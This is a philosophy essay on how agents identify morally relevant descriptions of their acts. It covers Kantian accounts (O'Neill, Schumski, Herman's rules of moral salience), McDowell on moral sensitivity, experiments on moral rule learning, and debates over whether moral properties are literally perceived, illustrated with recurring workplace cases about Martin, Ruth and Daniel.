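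O'Neill calls appraisal a mere preliminary. In her example, someone who has noticed bullying must still decide "whether to desist or to intervene". Vaccarino Bremner replies that seeing it as bullying, rather than as teasing to be laughed off, already points to intervening.

Both are partly right. "Bullying" does leave a bystander with choices, since he can step in at once, take the victim aside afterwards or report what he saw. But a bystander who sees only teasing will not consider any of these. O'Neill's word "desist" also applies to the bully, which makes the example harder for her, because Martin thinks he is teaching and so never considers whether to stop.

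Vaccarino Bremner makes two further points against treating appraisal as something separate. The first is that O'Neill allowed in 1975 that a maxim could be "inappropriate to the situation", and it is hard to see how an agent could avoid such a maxim if forming one did not include attending to the situation. This objection seems sound. The second is a warning that if practical judgment only shapes the world, it will end up being mainly about consequences. This is less convincing, because Daniel can shape his reply to be truthful without calculating its consequences.

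O'Neill asks in her 2004 essay how people can know that they are not overlooking morally significant descriptions of what they do. Under her distinction between practical and theoretical judgment, this is a question for theoretical judgment, but the distinction does not explain how to answer it.

### Schumski on what "universal" means

Schumski (2017), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, thinks that philosophers have misunderstood what Kant's theory is missing. On her view, his Formula of Universal Law seems to need an account of moral sensibility, roughly the capacity to notice what matters morally, but that account must not make the formula superfluous. After reviewing the existing solutions, she concludes that no account can meet both demands.

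Martin's case shows why the two demands are in tension. If his sensibility lets him notice only that Ruth has gone quiet, he has nothing to which he can apply the formula. If it lets him see that he is humiliating her and that this is a reason to stop, he hardly needs to imagine a world in which everyone corrects colleagues in public.

Schumski proposes to dissolve the problem by treating the formula itself as Kant's account of moral sensibility, so that no separate faculty has to supply it with a finished description. To make room for this, she rejects a standard assumption that a universal principle is simply one that covers every act of the kind it is about. On that assumption, a universal principle against lying must hold for every lie, so the verdict on an act depends on whether "lie" is the right description of it. Without the assumption, a principle against lying could be universal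 even if it did not hold for a lie told to a murderer at the door. The plumber story could then be both a lie and a way of protecting a friend without the two descriptions forcing opposite verdicts.

This would weaken Anscombe's objection considerably, but the usual CI procedure relies on the assumption Schumski rejects, that "universal" means "in every instance". The borrower's maxim fails only because he has to imagine *everyone* in need of money acting on it. A Kantian who gives up that assumption has to say what "universal" does mean, and then show that the borrower still fails. Rules would also lose their simplest use, because knowing that an act is a lie would no longer tell people whether the principle against lying holds for it.

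On the usual reading, the formula is at least meant to be a check that someone like Martin can run whatever his sensibility is like, even if it fails when his description leaves something out. If the formula *is* his sensibility, he also has no separate test when that sensibility is poor, and he will have to rely on Ruth or Daniel to tell him what he did.

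## How do Herman's rules of moral salience help a Kantian agent judge?

Barbara Herman published her essay "The Practice of Moral Judgment" in 1985 and reprinted it in a 1993 book of the same name. O'Neill tries to get the right description of an act from the agent's intention, but Herman accepts that agents also need moral knowledge that Kant's test does not supply. In a passage that O'Neill quotes, she writes that agents need "some understanding of their action" before the categorical imperative can be of any practical use. Kant's borrower has this understanding, since he wonders whether his promise is right before he tests anything. Martin lacks it when he cheerfully goes through Ruth's mistakes in front of the team.

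### What the rules contain

Herman suggests thinking of this knowledge as a set of rules, which she calls *rules of moral salience* (RMS). Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives their form as "x is morally salient", where x is a feature such as lying, stealing, helping someone or keeping a promise. The rule Daniel needs in the clinic case would be "passing on what someone told me in confidence is morally salient".

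Under this RMS, Daniel needs a justification only if he passes on what Ruth told him, and he may turn out to have one. The rule "do not betray confidences" would instead forbid him to pass it on. Herman says that the RMS do not generate duties. She describes them as "pre-procedural moral rules" in one place and "not themselves moral rules" in another, but she seems to mean that they are about moral matters without commanding anything.

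O'Neill describes the rules of moral salience (RMS) as a moral early warning system. The comparison fits lying and stealing, because the rules flag these acts for scrutiny and the agent must still judge whether a particular act is wrong. It fits helping less well. Suppose a woman on a station platform is struggling to get a pushchair up the stairs, and a man walks past with his mind on something else. He isn't planning to do anything about her, so he has no maxim to test, and Kant's procedure cannot prompt him to form one. Vaccarino Bremner points out that agents must know whether a situation calls for action before they can ask which action is right. A rule that marks other people's need could make the man notice that the woman needs help.

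The rules of moral salience are simple and leave out exceptions, even though most people think that some lies are justified. A rule could instead treat lying as salient *except* to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Someone who relied on that rule would not notice, when the murderer knocked, that she was about to lie, so she would not consider whether keeping the door shut would do just as well. Lying to the murderer still needs a justification, and there is a very good one. If exceptions belong to the justification, the rules can stay short enough for a child to learn. Tsu finds it unclear whether Herman's rules are meant to hold without exception. They can mark a feature as salient in every case even though the duties connected with them have exceptions.

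According to Herman, people typically acquire the RMS in childhood as part of their socialisation, a process she returned to in her Tanner Lectures, *Moral Literacy* (1997). She says the rules make up "the structure of moral sensitivity", and that people do not learn them as information about the world or as guidance for particular activities. Daniel might know that many people dislike having their secrets repeated in the same way he knows that many people dislike coriander. He might also follow an office policy of sending questions about absence to the personnel department. He could know the fact and follow the policy and still hear his manager's question as no different from a question about the printer, whereas an RMS changes how he hears it.

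### The clinic case with the rule and without it

Suppose Daniel remembers that Ruth asked him not to mention the clinic. In one version of the case, he grew up among people who kept secrets. In the other, everyone at home repeated whatever they heard, and nobody took a request to keep something quiet seriously.

| Step | Daniel has a rule about confidences | Daniel has no such rule |
|---|---|---|
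| What stands out to him | His manager is asking for something Ruth told him in confidence | His manager wants to know why Ruth left, and he knows why |
| His maxim | When my manager asks about something a colleague told me in confidence, I will tell him, in order to be helpful | When my manager asks me a simple question, I will answer truthfully, in order to be helpful |
| A world where everyone acts on it | Colleagues stop confiding in each other, so nobody has such information to give | Managers get truthful answers to simple questions |
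| Verdict | The maxim fails, and he may not tell | The maxim passes, and he tells |

The maxim in the middle column fails for much the same reason as the borrower's. Daniel can be helpful in this way only because Ruth confided in him, and she did so because she expected him to keep quiet. If everybody passed on confidences whenever a manager asked, and everybody knew it, people in Ruth's position would say nothing, and Daniel would have nothing to tell. A sceptic may answer that colleagues would still let a few things slip. Daniel would then have to ask whether he could will such a world, and he would find it hard to will because he sometimes needs to confide in people at work himself.

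This verdict rules out telling the manager about the clinic, but it doesn't give Daniel a reply. If he considers the plumber story, his rule about lying marks the falsehood as morally relevant, so he includes it in his maxim, and that maxim fails too. He then considers saying "You would have to ask her". His maxim is now to refer his manager to a colleague whenever the manager asks about something she said in confidence, to keep her secret without saying anything false. If everyone did this, managers would learn that "ask her" often means there is a secret. They still wouldn't know what it was, so the reply would still protect it, and the maxim passes.

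In the right-hand column, Daniel makes no mistake after the first row. Someone who checked only his reasoning would find nothing to correct, and reasoning more carefully from the same starting point would only make him more confident.

Noticing the confidence doesn't guarantee that it enters Daniel's maxim. Suppose he notices it but answers anyway because he likes to be helpful. O'Neill decides what belongs in a maxim by asking whether the act depends on it, and Daniel would have answered the same way if Ruth had told the whole office. By that standard, his maxim doesn't include the confidence, and it passes the test. To get the result in the middle column, a Kantian needs a standard that puts a feature into the maxim whenever the agent knows it needs justification, whether or not he cares about it. Kant's borrower fits this standard well, since his maxim is to promise repayment *though*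 he knows he never will repay. Herman's account also supports it. She says that the RMS may indicate "which actions should not be undertaken without moral justification", and Daniel can hardly justify passing on a confidence by testing a maxim that doesn't mention it.

### Why agents seldom need the test

Most of what Daniel does in a day has no feature that the rules mark as morally salient. On Herman's view, he has no reason to test a maxim before he makes tea, answers emails or books a meeting room. When the rules do mark a feature, he usually knows what to do already, so he can leave Ruth's purse alone without first imagining a world in which everyone steals.

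Herman also uses the idea of a *deliberative field*, roughly the range of considerations that a person treats as possible reasons for acting. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her later essays, *Moral Literacy*, illustrates it with a chicken tamale. Before the reviewer became a vegetarian, a tamale was always "on the menu". Now the reviewer's deliberation includes it only in a form that fits vegetarian principles. Daniel's wish to be helpful could work the same way. If his upbringing was good, he would wish to help his manager without giving Ruth away, and would not need to test a cruder wish simply to help.

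The same idea helps with the tennis player, whose innocent maxim fails the test. The RMS mark nothing about her game as morally salient, so she never has to test her maxim. But the test would still give the wrong verdict if she ran it out of curiosity. At best, the RMS keep people from using the test in some of the cases where it fails.

Herman expects the procedure to matter in hard cases. Suppose Ruth tells Daniel, again in confidence, that her tablets from the clinic make her drowsy but she is going to drive six colleagues to a building site anyway. Their manager asks Daniel whether she is all right. One rule marks the confidence and another the danger to the passengers. O'Neill quotes Herman's claim that the RMS help in such cases by "making perspicuous the morally significant features that make them hard". They show Daniel why he is torn but do not rank the two features, so he still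 needs a way to decide.

Daniel might test the maxim "when someone tells me in confidence about a serious danger to others and will not prevent it herself, I will tell somebody who can, in order to protect them". This maxim also has trouble meeting the standard that ruled out telling about the clinic. If everyone acted on it, people would be more reluctant to confide such dangers, and Daniel might never have heard about the tablets. He can reply that some people would still confide because they half want somebody to stop them. That may be true, but it would be very strange for the decision to warn six passengers to depend on how many such people there are.

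O'Neill asks how much agents still need the categorical imperative once they have the RMS. She thinks Herman is torn between treating the rules as something agents need before they can use the test and treating them as a separate basis for moral judgement, which would make the test largely unnecessary. The easy cases support her suspicion, because once Daniel sees that he would be giving away a confidence merely to be helpful, the last two rows of the table can seem like a formality. The minibus case gives Herman a better answer, since two rules apply there and neither settles the matter, so an agent still needs the test. But the answer is only as good as the test, and so far applying the test has led Daniel to consider whether people would keep confiding in each other, when he should be thinking about Ruth and her passengers.

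### What is wrong with violence?

Herman takes up this weakness in "Murder and Mayhem" (1989), using violence as her example. On Korsgaard's reading, a maxim of killing for gain fails because the killer could not enjoy his gains securely if everyone killed for gain. As *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* observes, this distorts what is wrong with killing by making murder look like an unfair advantage the killer takes while everyone else refrains.

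Herman argues that if moral judgement is to "guide moral perception", the test must reveal what makes an act wrong as well as give the correct verdict. Murder is a good case to try it on because people already know both that it is wrong and why. The requirement also connects the test to the rules of moral salience. A person who knows only that threats with weapons are salient may not notice a milder threat. If she understands why threatening people is wrong, she is more likely to notice the threat when a manager mentions, apparently in passing, that Daniel's own review is due next week and that he likes people to be open with him.

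Her account starts from the idea that people must be able to weigh reasons and set ends for themselves. On her reading, a maxim involves a contradiction in conception when everyone's acting on it would conflict with this independence. If everyone deceived others whenever it was useful, nobody could reliably act for reasons of their own, because other people would have planted so many of those reasons. The same would happen if everyone used violence to coerce others. Maxims of deception and violence therefore violate perfect duties.

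Herman treats violence differently when it isn't meant to make the victim do anything. Someone who knocks a stranger down stops him from doing what he wants, but does not take over his will. Herman thinks such maxims involve a contradiction in the will, because people cannot act effectively without a working body. A maxim of never helping others fails for a related reason, since people also depend on others to meet their essential needs. All these wrongs involve a failure to "assign correct value to rational agency".

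This is a clear improvement as an explanation of why violence is wrong, but the classification has odd consequences. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* points out that it puts holding a gun to someone's head in the same class as making a false promise, and so seems to leave out the violence that makes the gun so much worse. It also puts a brutal beating in the same broad class as failing to help. If perfect duties are stricter, forcing someone to act is worse than beating him for no purpose, simply because of its form. If they are not stricter, it is hard to see what the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties is for. The paper proposes modeling the wrong of violence on Kant's later discussion of suicide. On this model, all violence violates a perfect duty because it attacks the body on which a human being's capacity to reason depends.

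Either version relies on facts about human beings. People need a rule marking violence because they can be injured, and one about lying largely because they cannot read each other's minds. Herman calls the study of such facts "middle theory", which Wilson's *Middle Theory, Inner Freedom, and Moral Health* places between a high theory of value and a low theory of application. Middle theory describes the particular ways human agents are vulnerable, and so gives some guidance about what a person's rules should mark.

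### Deliberative presumptions

In her essays from this period, Herman also changes what follows when a maxim fails. A maxim combines a kind of act with a kind of reason for doing it. If the maxim of deceiving people to get what I want fails the test, the result is a *deliberative presumption* against deception. The agent must start by assuming that she may not deceive anyone, then consider whether anything could rebut that assumption. The failure therefore does not show that every deception is wrong, but having more of the same kind of reason cannot rebut the presumption. For example, a borrower who needs five thousand pounds has no better case for a false promise than one who needs fifty.

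Daniel's wish to be helpful cannot rebut the presumption against passing on what Ruth told him, but the danger to six passengers plausibly can. Even then, it justifies disclosing only what is needed to protect them. Daniel needs to tell his manager that Ruth shouldn't drive today, and he can do that without mentioning the clinic.

Some presumptions are harder to rebut than others. Herman allows that deception may sometimes be justified, but she writes that the value of "agential integrity" never gives way to preserving life or meeting needs. If so, someone who lies to the murderer at the door needs a better reason than saving a life. The liar might say that the murderer is trying to make her part of his attack and that she owes him no help with it. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* says that Herman's position on such priorities is unclear, and that it would be a mistake to treat even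 minor deceptions as worse than brutality because of their form.

Presumptions deal with the artificial maxims that troubled earlier Kantians. Suppose Daniel says that he lies to his manager only when he has a stone in his left shoe. Nobody has to work out what would happen if everyone adopted this policy, because a stone in a shoe is no reason to lie and so cannot rebut the presumption against lying. The man in Milkman's example, who intends to make just one false promise in his life, also fails to rebut the presumption against false promises, because the fact that he will make only one is no reason to make it.

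It is still hard to decide when one reason differs in kind from another. Daniel wants to tell the plumber story to spare Ruth embarrassment, not to gain anything for himself, which seems to distinguish him from the borrower. But he would still be shaping his manager's beliefs to get the result he prefers, just as the borrower does with the lender. Both descriptions are true, and Anscombe could reasonably ask which is relevant.

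### How much of Anscombe's objection does this answer?

Herman agrees with Anscombe that nothing in Kant's procedure settles which descriptions belong in a maxim, and offers the rules of moral salience as the stipulations Anscombe found missing. The rules succeed most clearly with the kind maxim, on which Daniel protects a friend's privacy. A Kantian who wants this maxim to mention the falsehood but not the number of words can now say that the rules mark only the lying as morally salient.

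A rule still helps only someone who can recognise the cases it covers. Daniel's rule marks passing on a confidence as morally salient, but when his manager asks why Ruth left early, the word "confidence" never comes up. Daniel has to see that an ordinary answer would pass one on. If he needs a further rule to see this, he will need another rule to apply that one, and so on.

Herman can reply that the rules have already shaped what Daniel sees, so he does not first describe the scene neutrally and then look them up. This stops the regress. But if the rules shape what he sees without anyone applying them, "rules" begins to look like a name for well-trained perception that a philosopher could afterwards summarise in short sentences. Tsu argues that no finite set of such sentences could cover everything that may become salient. The RMS also depend on culture and upbringing, as Vaccarino Bremner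 stresses, so someone who had learned bad ones would run Kant's test just as smoothly as Daniel does in the right-hand column.

### From a test to a system of duties

Ameriks (2022), reviewing Herman's *The Moral Habitat* (2021), reports that she now denies that there is a "categorical imperative procedure" at all. She describes duties as "transit points on a deliberative map" that leads to a system of actions, ends and institutions through which people can live as free and equal persons. Rohlf (2009), in *Kant on Determining One's Duty*, had already placed her at the substantive end of the range of Kant's interpreters and John Rawls at the formal end. *The Moral Habitat* takes her even further from Rawls's four-step test.

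On this later view, an agent has to understand what a duty is for in order to apply it. Ameriks gives the example of truthfulness, which serves people's ability to reason together by communicating. Telling the truth is the default, but a person may make an exception when doing so serves that same value. He thinks this easily resolves the case of the murderer at the door. It does make the case easier than it was for Kant, but someone with only the default rule and a vague idea of its purpose could talk herself into many exceptions.

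In her 2024 lecture *Duty and Deontology*, Herman no longer sorts duties into perfect and imperfect ones. Each duty has strict requirements at the top and more open-ended directives below them, and it has to fit with other duties in a system. The duty concerning the body, for instance, first rules out treating anyone's life or limbs as available for calculations of advantage, before any weighing starts. Further down, it directs people to look after their health and to support institutions that care for the sick. The Berkley Center's *Barbara Herman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, an account of her work in progress, explains that imperfect duties leave discretion because the agent ought to shape how he fulfils them.

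Herman could endorse a nearly absolute constraint on lying, but she adds in the lecture that people have discretion over what they reveal and need not answer every question. Daniel therefore needs no special defence for saying "You would have to ask her." She also says that protecting privacy can sometimes require someone to break a promise or say something untrue, and that neither consideration always takes priority. If Daniel's manager is known to treat "ask her" as proof that someone is ill, and to pass over ill people for promotion, the plumber story might be permissible, even though it failed earlier once Daniel included the falsehood in his maxim.

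Whether Daniel may tell the manager about Ruth depends partly on what privacy is for. Herman distinguishes two answers. If privacy protects an interest, people may weigh it against other interests and compensate someone for losing it. If it helps define the boundary of who a person is, they must take much more care, and no amount of extra leave would compensate Ruth for what Daniel told the manager. The clinic case seems closer to the second answer, because Ruth minds people at work knowing something about her that she did not choose to tell them, and would mind even if nothing else came of it.

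Herman's later view also changes the verdict on Martin. Ameriks describes a class of acts that Herman considers "not impermissible" but "wrong nonetheless". Her example is an extravagant gift, which breaks no rule and violates no right but puts pressure on the person who receives it. Martin's public correction of Ruth at the Monday meeting may well be such an act. His maxim passed the test, but Herman no longer has to find a contradiction in it to say that he treated Ruth wrongly.

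Herman can also say that Martin should have given Ruth a say. In the lecture, she compares a careful but silent dentist with one who warns the patient that something may hurt and asks her to speak up if it hurts too much. The pain is the same, but the second dentist pays attention to the patient's feelings and choices throughout the treatment. Herman calls this kind of talk *colloquy* and treats it as part of what many duties require. If Martin had asked Ruth on Friday whether he could use her page on Monday, he would not have needed to guess how she would feel. She could have told him, or suggested that he take her name off the page.

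This is the most useful advice for Martin so far, because he doesn't have to be good at imagining other people's reactions to follow it. But he still has to know when to ask. Herman says that people needn't discuss a small birthday present beforehand but may need to discuss a car or a puppy, and that in an emergency there may be no time to discuss anything. Martin would never give Ruth a puppy without asking her, but it hasn't occurred to him that he should also ask before putting her mistakes on a screen.

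## How do people learn to see what matters morally?

Martin knows that it is wrong to humiliate people, and his principles are much the same as Daniel's. But Martin takes Ruth's silence for concentration, while Daniel can see that she is ashamed.

In the best-known case in Blum's *Moral perception and particularity*, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train. There are no free seats, and one of the standing passengers is a woman with two full shopping bags. John is aware of her only as someone who is standing there, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. They may agree about whether to help people in discomfort, and John might get up at once if Joan nudged him. Blum asks how people come to perceive situations as they do, and says that ethical theory has neglected the question because it concentrates on rules, choices and right action.

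One lapse doesn't show much about John. Tsu points out that a tired person can overlook something his principles should have made him notice, and that if he acts as soon as someone reminds him, that is a sign he takes the relevant principle seriously. But if John misses other people's discomfort week after week, the difference between him and Joan is something she has learned that isn't a principle.

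### Learning to read a situation

Herman calls what Joan has learned *moral literacy*, a capacity to acquire moral knowledge and use it in judging and acting. She compares it with other kinds of literacy. Someone who can name and date the great operas of the nineteenth century but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Martin's knowledge about humiliation is a little like that person's knowledge of opera.

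On Herman's account, moral literacy starts with the difference between persons and things, and a practical grasp of what it means for persons to have moral claims. The Notre Dame review of her essays compares this first step to hearing the separate sounds in a spoken word, which, on one respected view, children must be able to do before they can read. The reviewer also calls this a rather sophisticated and very Kantian skill to start with. That seems fair, since a two-year-old who pats a crying playmate is probably responding to the crying and has no view about the status of persons. Herman does give pain an early role. She thinks that even a tired or stressed adult can usually take someone's pain as a sign that something is wrong, and stop what he is doing until he is surer of his judgement.

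Children then learn rules, much as a beginner cook follows recipes. An experienced cook can stop following recipes and trust her own taste, but Herman denies that moral learning ends the same way, because people have to justify what they do to those it affects, in terms that both sides can share. Children next learn the point of the rules. Suppose Daniel's parents taught him not to repeat what people tell him in private. If he had learned only the words, he might carefully keep a neighbour's biscuit recipe secret and still raise his eyebrows when his manager guesses that Ruth was at a clinic. Once he understands what the rule protects, he can see that raising his eyebrows would reveal her secret too.

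Teaching people what to look out for without teaching them why can make them see it where it isn't. Herman mentions children who have heard that dogs are dangerous and dirty and then recoil from a plainly friendly dog. She sees something similar in a school's decision to suspend a six-year-old boy for a kiss in the playground. She thinks a child that young can sexually harass someone, but that suspension was probably the wrong response. Many members of the public made the opposite mistake and used the case to belittle sexual harassment altogether.

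A child's feelings and desires change along with her concepts. In his review of Herman, Felix Koch stresses that the capacities she describes depend on one another and include emotions and motives as well as concepts. This matters for what people notice because, Herman argues, they pick out features of their circumstances as reasons by interpreting them through values they already accept.

However, people who notice more do not always respond better. In one of Herman's examples, someone notices only that another person is in pain, but asks, "How can I help?" and so hears about abuse and neglect. Someone else understands from the start that the person is a teenage mother of three, worn out by responsibility and poverty, but gives her a little money grudgingly. The first person soon learns more because helping leads her to ask new questions. If Herman is right, John would learn more by offering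 his seat a few times than by agreeing once more that people should be considerate.

Herman doesn't assume that anyone's upbringing goes entirely well. Character begins to form before a child can reflect on it, and the adults who form it have failings and blind spots. She compares someone raised this way to a driver who can't see over her right shoulder. We expect the driver to discover the gap in time, and then to adjust her mirrors or turn her head further. Similarly, a person who is told that his friendly teasing humiliates someone may still ask whether it really does. If it does, he has to stop, even if it felt like play to him. Martin can therefore do better before he has Joan's eye for discomfort, by taking it seriously when Daniel tells him about Ruth.

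Even a very good upbringing can't prepare people for everything, because they sometimes face what Herman calls *new moral facts*. Her examples include sexual harassment, date rape and claims made on behalf of ecosystems. Some of these wrongs are old, but established practice hid them, so parents could hardly have taught their children to spot them. Herman concludes that children should learn to hold their values in a form they can examine and revise. It is unclear how far that helps someone whose values are badly mistaken.

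### McDowell's sensitivity without a code

The philosopher John McDowell gives upbringing an even larger part. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he writes that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, which he calls "a sort of perceptual capacity". Her reason for acting is that the situation calls for it, whereas a lioness defending her cubs acts from blind instinct. But the kind person doesn't need the word "kind", and may think of what she does only as the thing to do.

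Kindness in this sense takmore than being gentle with people's feelings. Sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right, even though respecting it will upset another. A kind person has to be able to tell when that is so, and for this she needs the sensitivity that makes someone fair. McDowell generalises this, claiming that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all. Joan may well fall short of this very demanding standard and still notice a good deal that John misses.

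McDowell explains acting well in two stages, and noticing comes first. Suppose a man skips a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble. His concern for his friends, together with his awareness that this one needs comforting, explains what he does. But he has other concerns, and other facts about the evening could have engaged them. He sees the friend's trouble as the salient fact, and this shows his conception of how to live. If he is fully virtuous, the attractions of the party are *silenced* rather than outweighed, which means that on this occasion they don't strike him as reasons at all.

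Adults teach children to see what matters morally by showing them what to do in a few instances and talking a bit about why. After that, a child can go on to new cases without help. In McDowell's view, nobody learns this from a rulebook, because no code could capture it. However carefully someone wrote down her idea of how to live, she would meet cases where applying the rules mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she hadn't changed her mind since writing them.

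McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that the child need not have worked out a general principle from these instances. A pupil who has learned to add two writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted the rule of adding two, but it also fitted whatever he was really doing. People are confident that ordinary pupils won't do this, and McDowell thinks their confidence is justified. But saying that a pupil has the rule inside him doesn't support that confidence any further, because the only evidence for the rule is the same finite run of numbers. McDowell thinks the confidence rests on the interests, feelings and sense of "what is similar to what else" that people share, which the American philosopher Stanley Cavell had pointed out. Cavell called these "forms of life", a term he took from Wittgenstein.

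McDowell then compares two ways of putting the puzzle about teaching. One can ask how a child who has had so little instruction goes on correctly, or how that child guesses the right universal formula. He thinks the second question is, if anything, harder. He answers the first by saying that, among people who share a human nature and a form of life, this kind of teaching simply does change and enrich the similarities a learner is sensitive to. He admits that this is remarkable.

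The teaching can continue into adulthood. When two people disagree about a hard case and one of them is reduced to saying, "Don't you see?", he can still describe the case better, or remind the other what a concept is for. Daniel might tell Martin that Ruth spent that hour looking at her own initials at the bottom of the screen. McDowell insists that this is still an appeal to reason, even though it doesn't prove anything the way a deduction does.

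Herman has children begin with rules, and McDowell with a few instances and some talk about them, but both think that a well-taught person can deal with cases her teachers never mentioned. They differ over how much explanation can do. For Herman, learners need reasons that they can state and defend to other people, and that let them revise what they were taught. McDowell also allows for argument and persuasion, but he thinks that every argument ultimately depends on a shared sense of what resembles what, which nobody can step outside to check. Herman's account is more helpful for Martin's Monday meeting. A few people laughed, so some of the team share Martin's sense of what is harmless fun, and Ruth needs a way to tell them that they are wrong.

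### How much a few examples can teach

Experiments on rule learning bear on McDowell's puzzle because they offer an answer to the question he thought was harder. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues asked where people get fine moral distinctions, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. Some researchers credit emotion, and others an inborn moral grammar. Nichols and colleagues suggest that people learn these distinctions by drawing a sensible statistical inference from the examples they meet.

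Their participants saw sample violations of a rule and then judged whether new cases violated it too. The samples had the form "X did an action that caused a certain outcome", according to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016). Participants readily extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome. In the terms of these experiments, they took the rule to be *act-based*.

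The inference relies on the *size principle*, which May (2023) illustrates with dice in a review of Nichols's book *Rational Rules*. Suppose a die has either four sides or twelve, and four rolls come up 3, 1, 4 and 2. Either die could have produced these numbers, but the four-sided die was more likely to. If a hypothesis allows *k* equally likely results, the probability of any particular series of *n* results is (1/*k*)ⁿ. That is 1 in 256 for the four-sided die and 1 in 20,736 for the twelve-sided die, so the rolls favour the smaller die by 81 to 1. A single roll would have favoured it by only 3 to 1. Rules work similarly. A rule against causing an outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against causing it *or* letting it happen. If the wider rule were in force, one would expect some examples of people letting the outcome happen, so the longer none appear, the stronger the evidence for the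 narrower rule.

Daniel may well have learned about confidences this way, with his parents correcting him only when he had said something he shouldn't have. Suppose he now finds Ruth's clinic appointment card in the photocopier tray, where his manager will see it. If his rule is act-based, the card won't stand out to him as his business, because he didn't put it there.

The size principle can't be the whole explanation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the earlier experiments inferred an act-based rule from a single violation, although one example should shift the odds only a little. They propose that people expect a new rule to be act-based because they have noticed that most of the rules they know are. An inborn bias would also explain the result, but in Ayars and Nichols's studies, changing the examples participants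 saw shifted their expectation. That is hard to reconcile with a bias fixed from birth, though it doesn't rule out an inborn bias that experience can override.

Children can also use the statistics of examples, at least from about age seven. In a later experiment, 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight watched violations of an unfamiliar rule, drawn from one of two unfamiliar groups, and judged whether the rule applied only to that group. Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds followed the statistical evidence, while younger children tended to apply the rule to everyone, whatever the evidence. Both adults and children inferred that the rule applied to everyone more often than the statistical model predicted.

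McDowell thought that if learners had to find a general formula, they would have to make a leap of divination. The size principle answers him by replacing the leap with a calculation, but the calculation can only compare rules that the learner is already considering. The narrowest rule that fits Daniel's childhood examples forbids repeating those particular secrets in that particular kitchen, and the size principle, taken alone, favours it over every other rule. No child learns that rule. To avoid it, Daniel must already treat the kitchen as unimportant and the difference between telling and not telling as something that might matter. Like the earlier maxim that mentioned the photocopier and the date, the rule is loaded with irrelevant details, and a preference for small sets of cases makes such rules more attractive. Something must determine which similarities the learner considers before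 the calculation begins. McDowell's shared sense of similarity could be part of it, and so could the expectations that Ayars and Nichols describe, although children need some idea of which features to count before they can form those expectations.

The results suggest that people can learn quite specific moral rules from very few examples, and that general methods of inference may explain a good part of how they do it. Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* that parts of our moral system are rational in one sense because people learn them through such inference, and that some central moral rules are also rational in a second sense because they help people achieve common goals.

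Neither sense makes a rule correct. A participant who inferred an act-based rule judged correctly if that was the rule the experimenters had in mind, and nobody asked whether it was a good one. Similarly, if Daniel's parents only ever corrected him for talking, it was reasonable of him to conclude that the family rule was about talking, but most people would still say that he ought to turn over Ruth's card. Showing that his rule serves a common goal wouldn't make it correct either, since an office where nobody touches other people's papers may run very smoothly even though Ruth's card is left unturned.

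### Does Joan literally see it?

Even if Joan has learned well, it is debatable whether she *sees* the woman's discomfort or the fact that someone ought to help her. She may instead see bags and a strained arm and infer the rest very quickly.

As Tsu summarises Audi's view, moral properties don't reduce to natural ones, but people can perceive them indirectly, through the natural properties that ground them. In Tsu's example, a witness sees a man stab another repeatedly while the victim begs him to stop. On Audi's view, the witness can perceive the wrongness by perceiving the stabbing, because the stabbing makes the act wrong. Daniel could likewise see Martin put Ruth's page on the screen, see her face fall, and thereby perceive that Martin is wronging her.

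Pekka Väyrynen, in *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018), thinks there is a simpler explanation. In his view, the witness perceives the knife, the blood and the screams, but not the wrongness. Her moral beliefs, training and habits then lead her from these perceptions to the thought that this is wrong, so quickly that she doesn't notice the step and the thought feels immediate.

Audi's and Väyrynen's accounts both predict that the experience will feel immediate, so how it feels can't decide between them. A fluent reader understands the word "fire" automatically, without working it out from the letters, but few people would conclude that danger is a visible property of the ink. Väyrynen's explanation also has the advantage of relying only on moral beliefs and habits, which everyone already accepts that people have. Audi can answer that recognising a friend's face takes training too, and we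 still call it seeing.

The dispute matters most for justification. If the witness relies on background beliefs, her new belief is only as justified as they are, but if she perceives the wrongness, she may be justified even though she couldn't defend any general belief about killing. The dispute matters much less for learning. On either account, Joan needed training to respond as she does, and McDowell's point that a kind person is reliably sensitive to other people's needs still holds if that sensitivity consists of fast, habitual thinking.

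Iris Murdoch's most famous example is hard to treat as literal vision. A woman, M, thinks her daughter-in-law, D, is juvenile. After reflecting on her own prejudices, M comes to find D refreshingly simple. If this second view is right, M has learned something, even though D's behaviour needn't have changed and M can reflect while D is out of the room. *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* asks whether M's perception has really changed or whether talk of vision is a metaphor here, and what would make her second view more accurate than the first.

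Psychologists have tried to test whether moral content reaches awareness more easily than other content. In *The Moral Pop-out Effect*, Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel (2014) flashed strings of letters so briefly that people could only just make them out, and asked whether each string was a word. Only some of the words were related to morality, and participants recognised these more often than the others across three experiments. Gantman and Van Bavel concluded that moral concerns shape what people become aware of.

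Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2015) replied in *Enhanced Visual Awareness for Morality and Pajamas?* that the moral words were related in meaning, while the comparison words were not. Reading one word makes related words easier to recognise, a familiar effect of memory. When Firestone and Scholl ran the same kind of test with words about clothing, and again with words about transport, those words "popped out" too. This suggests that the moral words popped out because they were related, rather than because human vision is specially tuned to morality.

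The original effect seems reliable. Gantman and colleagues (2020) found it again in *The Time Course of Moral Perception* while recording electrical activity from participants' scalps. This activity differed between words and non-words about 200 milliseconds after they appeared, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds later. But the replication doesn't count against Firestone and Scholl's explanation, which also predicts the effect. The timing doesn't settle much either, because a difference that appears after the brain has begun to tell words from non-words could reflect what the words mean. On this evidence, their explanation is better because it also accounts for the result with pyjamas.

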